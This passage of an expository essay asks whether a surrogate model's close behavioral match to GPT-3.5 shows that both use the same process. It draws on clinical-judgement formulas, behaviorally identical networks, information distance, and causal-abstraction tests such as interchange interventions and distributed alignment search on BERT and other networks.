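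*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is more pessimistic about such evidence in the study of people. It argues that psychologists cannot use processing times and verbal reports to choose between rival computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. On this view, psychologists would have to study the brain as well as behavior.

### Formulas that predict clinicians

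Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, studied how people turn a set of facts about someone into a single judgement. He modeled each judge with a weighted sum:

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

Here J is the judgement, each X is a piece of information, and each A is a weight chosen to fit that judge's decisions as closely as possible. Two judges each rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The formulas' results correlated 0.948 and 0.829 with their ratings. Neither judge was perfectly consistent when rating the same people again several days later. After Hoffman allowed for this inconsistency, the correlations rose to about 1 and 0.907.

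Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction would not mean that anyone had "discovered" the mental process. The formulas X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) look different but give the same result whenever X + Y is not negative. If one predicts a judge's ratings, so does the other, and the ratings can't show which the judge uses, if either.

The term *paramorphic model* comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Similarly, a paramorphic model of a judge matches the judge at one level of description and may differ at another.

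Hoffman also tried a model based on a judge's own account. A psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight test scores said he looked for patterns, such as two scores that mattered only when both were extreme. A formula based on this description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, and a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. We can't tell from the correlations whether the psychologist was wrong about how he decided or whether the weighted sum predicted his ratings without describing his thinking.

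Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explains why many sets of weights produce similar results in a weighted sum. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though their weights are reversed.

Formulas fitted to experts' judgements usually predicted real outcomes better than the experts themselves. Dawes and Corrigan found that formulas with random weights did about as well when they fixed only whether each factor counted for or against. The fitted formulas' success therefore may not show that they had captured the experts' knowledge and removed their inconsistency. In one study, psychology students predicted other students' grades. The average correlation with the actual grades was 0.33 for the students' own predictions, 0.50 for formulas fitted to those predictions and 0.51 for formulas with random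 weights.

A close match between an SSM and GPT-3.5 would need a similar control. Researchers could give the same ten phrase vectors to an ordinary classifier that has no phrase pairs or rules, and train it on the same labels. If the classifier matched GPT-3.5 as closely as the SSM did, the SSM's match would not be evidence that GPT-3.5 uses the pairs and rules.

### Two networks with identical behavior

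He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two small networks that behave identically in one kind of test but work differently inside. Each network consists of units that are either on or off and all update at once.

In the recurrent network, each of four units reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The units are correct 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. In the other network, a chain, each unit copies the one before it and is correct 69.7% of the time. The input to both networks is the state of unit 1. The experimenter reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain.

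Without mistakes, both networks would return the input. The chain does this by copying it twice. In the recurrent network, unit 1 affects the other three units at the first update, and those three determine unit 1 at the second. The other units' starting states cancel out because each counts twice, and adding two never changes whether a total is odd.

The mistakes also have the same overall effect. If a unit is correct with probability p, let r = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect reliability. The r values of the steps between input and output multiply:

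- **Recurrent network:** 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155
- **Chain:** 0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155

Converting this back to a probability gives (1 + 0.155) / 2, so the output matches the input about 57.8% of the time in both networks. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at this delay has the same chance of seeing each result with either network, so no number of trials would provide evidence about which network it is.

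Observing one internal unit is enough to tell the two networks apart. Suppose units 1 and 3 start on and unit 4 starts off. In the recurrent network, unit 2 receives input from an even number of active units, so it should be off after one update, and it is off 80% of the time. In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1, so it is on 69.7% of the time. Other starting states separate the networks less well. With a balanced mix of starting states and a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the recurrent network when it is the true one. Recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

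Recording only some internal units is not enough either. In a five-unit network with two unrecorded units, He and colleagues found that recordings of any length revealed only the product of those two units' r values. Setting one of the unrecorded units directly could distinguish networks that had produced identical recordings. They note that each equivalence they constructed holds only for a particular delay or recording, so it can fail under a different test.

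### Information distance

He and colleagues generalize this into a condition for when an experiment can establish a claim about how a network works. The hardest false alternative to rule out is the one whose results would look most like the real network's. The *information distance* is the average evidence per trial against this alternative when the experimenter divides the trials among the available tests in the best way. If the distance is zero, no amount of data from those tests can establish the claim.

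As a formula, it is

D\*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the real mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each a is a kind of trial, wₐ is the share of trials of that kind, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its results. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because the closest alternatives may only approach a limit.) KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly an average result favors one set of probabilities over another:

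KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

For input-output trials on the two networks, P and Q are the same, so every logarithm is log 1 and the divergence is 0. With natural logarithms, recording unit 2 gives a divergence of about 0.17.

If an experimenter accepts a risk α of asserting a false claim, a method that is sure to assert the true one needs at least log(1/α) / D\* trials on average. For α = 0.05, if the chain were the only alternative to the recurrent network, the minimum would be 3.0 / 0.17, or about 17 trials. A claim with many alternatives may need far more, because the experiment must rule out the closest of them.

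The alternatives to the claim that GPT-3.5 compares phrases include every other process that would give the same labels. At least one exists in principle, a table that lists GPT-3.5's response to every possible prompt. The table would be finite because prompts have a maximum length. If it counts as an alternative, the information distance is zero for any test that uses only text. We can reasonably dismiss the table because no real model could store it, but that argument depends on what models can be like, and more labels would not support it.

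### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

The recurrent network and the chain were artificial examples, but ordinary training also produces networks with the same behavior and different internals. He and his colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of ones and zeros and report after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

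They then replaced the states of some hidden units with the states that another input produced, and checked whether the network's answer changed accordingly. They were looking for the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. That set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Language models differed in a similar way. One test used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that carried the answer. With a 95% threshold, some models needed two heads and others three, although the models differed only in the random seed used in training.

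The recurrent network and the chain are stronger evidence of different algorithms than these counts are. Two networks could follow the same steps even if one kept its running answer in two units and the other spread it across three. The count can also change abruptly when a network barely changes. In one case it fell from four units to three between two training checkpoints, with almost no change in accuracy. The results do establish that networks with perfect accuracy can be arranged differently inside, so a surrogate that matched every answer could still be wrong about where and how the network stores the information it uses.

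### What behavior can rule out

Comparing behavior is still useful because a mismatch is evidence against a shared process. For Hoffman's second judge, for example, the weighted sum left 17.7% of the variation in the ratings unexplained after the adjustment for inconsistency, so it was probably not the judge's whole method. This mismatch is more informative than the near-perfect fit for the first judge. To draw the same kind of conclusion about GPT-3.5, researchers would need a surrogate that correctly implements the hypothesis being tested, which the SSMs did not do.

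A close match can also be strong evidence if it would be unlikely under the rival hypotheses. Suppose we initially give the HGE a 50% probability and, if it is true, we would see a close match 90% of the time. On easy captions, we might see one 60% of the time under the rivals, because any competent solver gets most labels right. A close match would then raise the HGE's probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If we chose pairs on which the rivals would match only 10% of the time, the same result would raise it to 90%.

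Testing well-chosen inputs can therefore distinguish between hypotheses that someone has written down, if those hypotheses predict different answers for some inputs. It can't rule out a process that nobody has thought of and that would produce the same answers the favored hypothesis predicts.

Ordinary inputs are often a poor choice for comparing how two systems decide. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and image-recognition networks were both about 96% accurate on the normal photographs in their study, which left few mistakes to compare. They therefore relied on altered images, and they point out that neuroscientists learned what cells in the visual system respond to by showing animals unnatural bar-like patterns.

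Tests with altered inputs can cast doubt on a close match, as they recently did for the language model Centaur. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and it then predicted people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues report that when later tests removed the task instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still predicted the choices of people who had seen the original instructions. People rely on the instructions to know what the task is, so Centaur was probably predicting their choices from other patterns in the data.

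### Uses that do not require a similar process

Whether a surrogate needs to share its target's process depends on how it will be used. Engineers often use surrogates to replace slow computer simulations, as described in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025). This lets them try many settings quickly, and the surrogate's inner workings don't matter as long as its answers are close enough for those settings.

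Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that a surrogate can provide understanding even without resembling its target. He compares short rule lists and small decision trees with toy models in science, such as Boyle's law, a highly simplified account of how a gas's pressure relates to its volume. Such models are useful because people can draw conclusions about the target from them, whether or not they share its structure. For example, loan applicants might learn from a small decision tree that a bank's model usually refuses people with short credit histories, even if the model has no separate step that checks this.

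This kind of understanding covers which features go with which answers, not how the model gets from one to the other. It also requires reasonable fidelity, but anyone who used the small SSM to infer GPT-3.5's label would be wrong on more than two fifths of the pairs.

*Learning from learning machines* (2021) proposes using surrogates for scientific discovery, to find out what AI models have learned about the world. It argues that surrogates used this way need scientific or counterfactual validation beyond what surrogates in general require.

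| Use of the surrogate | What has to match | Is a similar process necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a slow or costly model | Answers on the expected inputs | No |
| Making the decisions itself | Nothing, if its own answers are good enough | No |
| Showing which features go with which answers | Answers across the relevant inputs | No |
| Advising people how to get a different answer | Responses to the changes they could make | No |
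| Predicting answers to unfamiliar kinds of input | Answers that nobody has checked yet | Not strictly, but it is the main reason to expect a match |
| Explaining how the model reached an answer | Intermediate steps | Yes |
| Finding a faulty step inside the model | Intermediate steps and where they occur | Yes |

A surrogate that makes the decisions itself avoids the problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid systems in which readable rules handle some inputs and a black-box model handles the rest. When a rule handles an input, it is the actual reason for the answer, whether or not the black-box model would have given the same one.

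Braun and Kunz wanted to explain how GPT-3.5 reaches its labels, which would have required more than high fidelity. A close match would have been enough for someone who wanted a cheap substitute for GPT-3.5 on simple photo captions, but they would have had little reason to trust it on other sentences. Captions rarely name people or places, so testing a surrogate only on captions would not show that GPT-3.5 may change its answer when "India" is replaced with "Helsinki".

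## Testing the internal steps of open models

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for a surrogate's intermediate judgements inside the network and check whether the network uses them. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with GPT-3.5. Several studies have done it with open models trained for NLI, and one tested a hypothesis close to Braun and Kunz's.

The studies test whether a simple procedure is a *causal abstraction* of a network. This means that each variable in the procedure corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing that part has the same effect on the network's answer as changing the variable has on the procedure's.

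### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then add the third. If the network does the same, it must hold the sum of the first two numbers somewhere. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a location in the network that might hold the partial sum. Matching variables to locations in this way is called an *alignment*.
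2. Give the network 4, 5 and 6, and record the state at that location. If the hypothesis is right, this state represents 9.
3. Give the network 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state at that location with the recorded one before the network finishes.
4. Make the same change in the procedure. With the partial sum set to 9 and the third number still 3, it gives 12.

The replacement in the third step is an *interchange intervention*. If the network also answers 12, it passes this trial. An answer of 6 would mean that the location had no effect, and 15 would suggest that the location held the total of all three numbers. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same answer for every pair of inputs and the location matched to the third number passes the same test.

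A more common method, called probing, trains a classifier to read a variable from the network's internal state. Geiger and colleagues show how this can mislead. They describe a network with three hidden units that hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and an output that depends only on the second unit. A probe would find x + y in the first unit, but swapping that unit's state would not change the output.

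Real networks rarely agree with the procedure after every swap, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the two agree. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are true. The network answers correctly for all four possible inputs but agrees with the matching procedure after only 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%.

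### Phrase relations in BERT and an LSTM

In their NLI study, Geiger and colleagues used artificial sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". Each sentence follows a fixed template with a subject, a verb and an object, plus quantifiers such as "every" and "no" and optional adjectives, adverbs and negation. The labels come from natural logic, a system for deriving the relation between two sentences from the relations between their parts. The derivation forms a tree that starts with the relations between matching words and combines them into relations between noun phrases, between verb phrases and finally between the sentences.

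This tree and Braun and Kunz's HGE both compare phrases in pairs and apply fixed rules. But the tree compares only matching phrases, and it accounts for how quantifiers and negation change a relation. One pair in the dataset is "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The first sentence's verb phrase entails the second's once "does not" is set aside, and the tree uses this entailment to derive a contradiction between the sentences. The SSM's rules cannot turn an entailment between phrases into a contradiction between sentences.

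Geiger and colleagues trained two networks on about 500,000 of these pairs. One was BERT, already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The other was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence, and it started from random weights. BERT labeled 88.5% of the test pairs correctly. The LSTM labeled only 46.3% correctly, although it had learned its training examples almost perfectly.

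They then took 1,000 examples that the network had labeled correctly and swapped internal states between them for all one million ordered pairs. They did this for each relation in the tree and each location they considered. Because they did not expect a perfect match, they looked for the largest subset of examples in which every swap gave the tree's answer. They also required at least one swap in the subset to change the label, which ruled out locations that had no effect.

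For almost every relation in the tree, BERT matched on what Geiger and colleagues call a significant number of examples, while the LSTM matched on far fewer. The best location for the relation between the two object noun phrases was in the fourth of BERT's 12 layers, above the adjective in the premise's object. Probes found information about this relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps worked at only a few.

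These results are good evidence that BERT used some of the tree's intermediate relations. They are weaker evidence that it followed the whole tree, because Geiger and colleagues tested each relation separately, and the examples that passed for one may not have passed for another. The researchers also chose the best location and the largest subset after seeing the results, which made a match more likely.

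The training makes the finding less surprising too. Both networks had also learned from labels for the phrase pairs within each sentence pair, so BERT had been taught the intermediate judgements that the tree uses. Without these labels, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The study shows that a language model can learn to use phrase relations, but not that one would do so without being taught, and nothing suggests that GPT-3.5 received this kind of training.

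The 2022 study tested BERT on the same dataset and found that correct labels did not guarantee the expected intermediate step. After Geiger and colleagues added training examples made by exchanging verb phrases between sentences, BERT labeled the evaluation pairs perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy for the verb-phrase relation was very low. They tested only locations above the first sentence's verb, so BERT may have held the relation elsewhere. When they trained BERT to give the procedure's answer after each interchange intervention, both scores came close to 100%.

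### Negation and learned alignments

An earlier paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), tested a simpler procedure. Its dataset, MoNLI, contains 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and one of the two words is more general than the other. For example, "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". Labeling a pair correctly therefore takes two steps: finding the relation between the two words, then reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

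A BERT model trained only on SNLI correctly labeled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, apparently because it ignored the negation. After further training on negated pairs, it correctly labeled 90.0% of new ones, even though they involved words it had not seen changed in a negated sentence.

The researchers then tested whether this retrained model used the relation between the words. Suppose a negated pair changes "trees" to "elms". The label is entailment, because someone who has no trees has no elms. Another pair changes "pugs" to "dogs", and here the first word entails the second. If we swap this relation into the negated pair, the "not" should reverse it and make the label neutral.

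The researchers ran about seven million swaps at one location in BERT's third layer and found four subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, in which BERT always behaved as the procedure predicts. If the swaps had affected the labels at random, even one subset of more than 20 examples would have been extremely unlikely. But the largest subset is less than 4% of the dataset. A more thorough search might have found larger ones, since they tested every pair at only one location and did not check every possible subset.

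They also assumed that a single location in the network would hold the relation. A network can instead spread a variable over many units, each of which also carries other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

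h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. With inputs 0 and 1, the sum is 0.60 and the output is "false". If we then replace h₁ with its value for inputs 1 and 1, which is 0.60, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output stays "false". The output would have changed to "true" if h₁ represented the first input, but each unit mixes the two inputs. If we treat h₁ and h₂ as coordinates and rotate them by 20 degrees, we recover x₁ and x₂, and swapping those works every time.

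Their method, distributed alignment search, learns such a rotation automatically. It adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the procedure's answers, without changing the network's weights. On MoNLI, it found an alignment in BERT's ninth layer with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, measured on the data used to learn the rotation.

A second search weakened this result. It showed that the apparent representation of the relation between the two words could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one identifying each word. BERT was representing both words at that point, but it had not necessarily computed how they were related. In a different task, where a small network compared pairs of objects, the same search could not split the variable for "these two are equal" into the objects' identities.

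The distinction matters for the HGE, according to which GPT-3.5 classifies each pair of phrases. A network that represents "grass" and "couch" together has the information needed to detect a contradiction, but it may not have detected one yet.

### Testing one of the SSM's variables

Researchers could use the same approach to test whether an open language model computes the SSM's hidden variables, each of which gives the relation between one premise phrase and one hypothesis phrase. The three sentence pairs below, which all have a woman as the subject, would test the variable that compares the locations.

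| Name | Premise | Hypothesis | Locations | Verbs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | She is reading in a park | She is reading outdoors | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Kitchen | She is reading in a park | She is reading in a kitchen | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Library | She is sleeping in a building | She is reading in a library | Neutral | Contradiction | Contradiction |

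The outdoors and kitchen pairs differ only in the relation between the locations. If the model computes this relation, copying the state that represents it from the kitchen pair into the outdoors pair should change the label from entailment to contradiction. Copying the state in the other direction should change the label from contradiction to entailment.

That test alone would not be enough, because the swapped state might contain the kitchen pair's final label rather than the relation between its locations. A swap from the library pair into the outdoors pair separates these possibilities. The library pair's locations are neutral, since a building may or may not be a library, but its verbs make the final label contradiction. The HGE predicts neutral after the swap. If the state contains the final label, the result should be contradiction, and if the state has no effect, the label should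 remain entailment.

A neutral answer would still be consistent with a state that stores the words "building" and "library" for the model to compare later. If researchers can find a separate part for each word, they should swap only the part for "library". The model would then compare "park" with "library" and should answer contradiction. A state that holds only the relation could not be divided this way.

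A few choices would affect how much the test could show:

- **Where to look:** If the premise comes first, a model that reads from left to right cannot represent the relation until it reaches the hypothesis's location.
- **What to predict:** The SSM also compares phrases of different types, and one of those comparisons might support "outdoors" even after the swap. Researchers should therefore make the same swap in the SSM and use its label as the prediction.
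- **How to score:** As with altered inputs, swaps that should change the label need a separate score from swaps that should not.
- **What to compare with:** The same search should fail on a network with random weights and succeed on one trained to follow the HGE. The 2022 training method could produce the second network.

### Alignments that fit any procedure

A successful search for an alignment is convincing only if it could have failed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, researchers can in principle align any network perfectly with any procedure for the task if they place no limits on the alignment.

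The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a hidden state identifies its input. A flexible enough alignment can therefore compute what the procedure would do with that input, and the third assumption guarantees that some hidden state makes the network give the same answer. The alignment then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

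Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used the task from the previous section, completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name, and tested for a procedure that first determines the order in which the names appear. When the alignment was flexible, language models with random weights matched this procedure perfectly, although they could not do the task.

However, the alignment failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. The proof guarantees only that a perfect alignment exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Researchers should therefore learn an alignment for the SSM's variables from some words and test it on others.

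Restricting the alignment to rotations, as in the 2023 study, also helps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of such alignments rose during training along with the model's own ability. They recommend this restriction when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they know of no general rule for choosing how flexible an alignment should be. Rotations are not a complete safeguard, because in the 2023 study interchange intervention accuracy rose above chance even in a random network once the network had far more hidden units than inputs.

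### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

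The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could search it extensively. They tried two procedures for XOR and found 159 alignments, some for each procedure, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Two different procedures therefore passed the same internal test on one network, whereas the previous section described different networks with the same behavior.

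They also worked in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting their units. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. The number of explanations grew with network size and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four. Fewer than 2% of the networks they trained had exactly one perfect alignment.

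Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. Still, a perfect score in an open model would not be enough to accept the HGE. Researchers would also have to show that rival procedures, such as one that compares each hypothesis phrase with the whole premise, score worse.

Méloux and colleagues also point out that an explanation meant only to predict or control a model may not need to be unique, but Braun and Kunz wanted their explanations to do more than that.

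### Comparing models without naming the procedure

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test of whether two models use the same procedure that doesn't require first working out what that procedure is. They make variants of each model by changing components that play no part in the task. They then measure how closely a linear transformation can map one model's internal states to another's.

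If two models use the same procedure, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second. Sun and Toneva measure this with a score called congruity, which is 1 when the comparison does not distinguish the models and 0 when each variant is always closer to its own original.

They tested the score on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

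The method requires access to both models' internal states. Researchers must already know which components matter for the task, or they could not safely change the others. The models' outputs must be fairly similar, and their internal states must preserve the important differences between procedures in a form that a linear comparison can detect.

These requirements make the method a poor fit for comparing an SSM with a language model, because the SSM has no comparable layers of internal states. The method is better suited to checking whether two open models do NLI the same way.

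Comparisons of this kind can also depend on technical choices. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared the parts of two networks that mattered for predicting the next step of a proof. The networks seemed to share many attention heads when the researchers used a fixed rule to choose among heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when they chose at random.

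### From an open model to GPT-3.5

To learn about GPT-3.5 with these methods, researchers would have to use an open model as a stand-in, and their findings would be evidence mainly about that model.

Sun and Toneva's results show why a finding from open models may not carry over to GPT-3.5. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies also found that the two families use different components for this task. If language models differ on such a simple task, they may well differ on NLI.

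A stand-in would be more convincing if it also behaved like GPT-3.5. Researchers could choose open models that reproduce GPT-3.5's saved answers, especially its mistakes and the labels it changed when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names. This would narrow the choice, but researchers would again be inferring a similar process from similar behavior.

Testing models from several families would help more. If they all computed the relations between phrases and used them to choose a label, the HGE would become more plausible for GPT-3.5 too, and if none did, less plausible. If only some did, we would learn that language models can do NLI in more than one way, but not which way GPT-3.5 did it.
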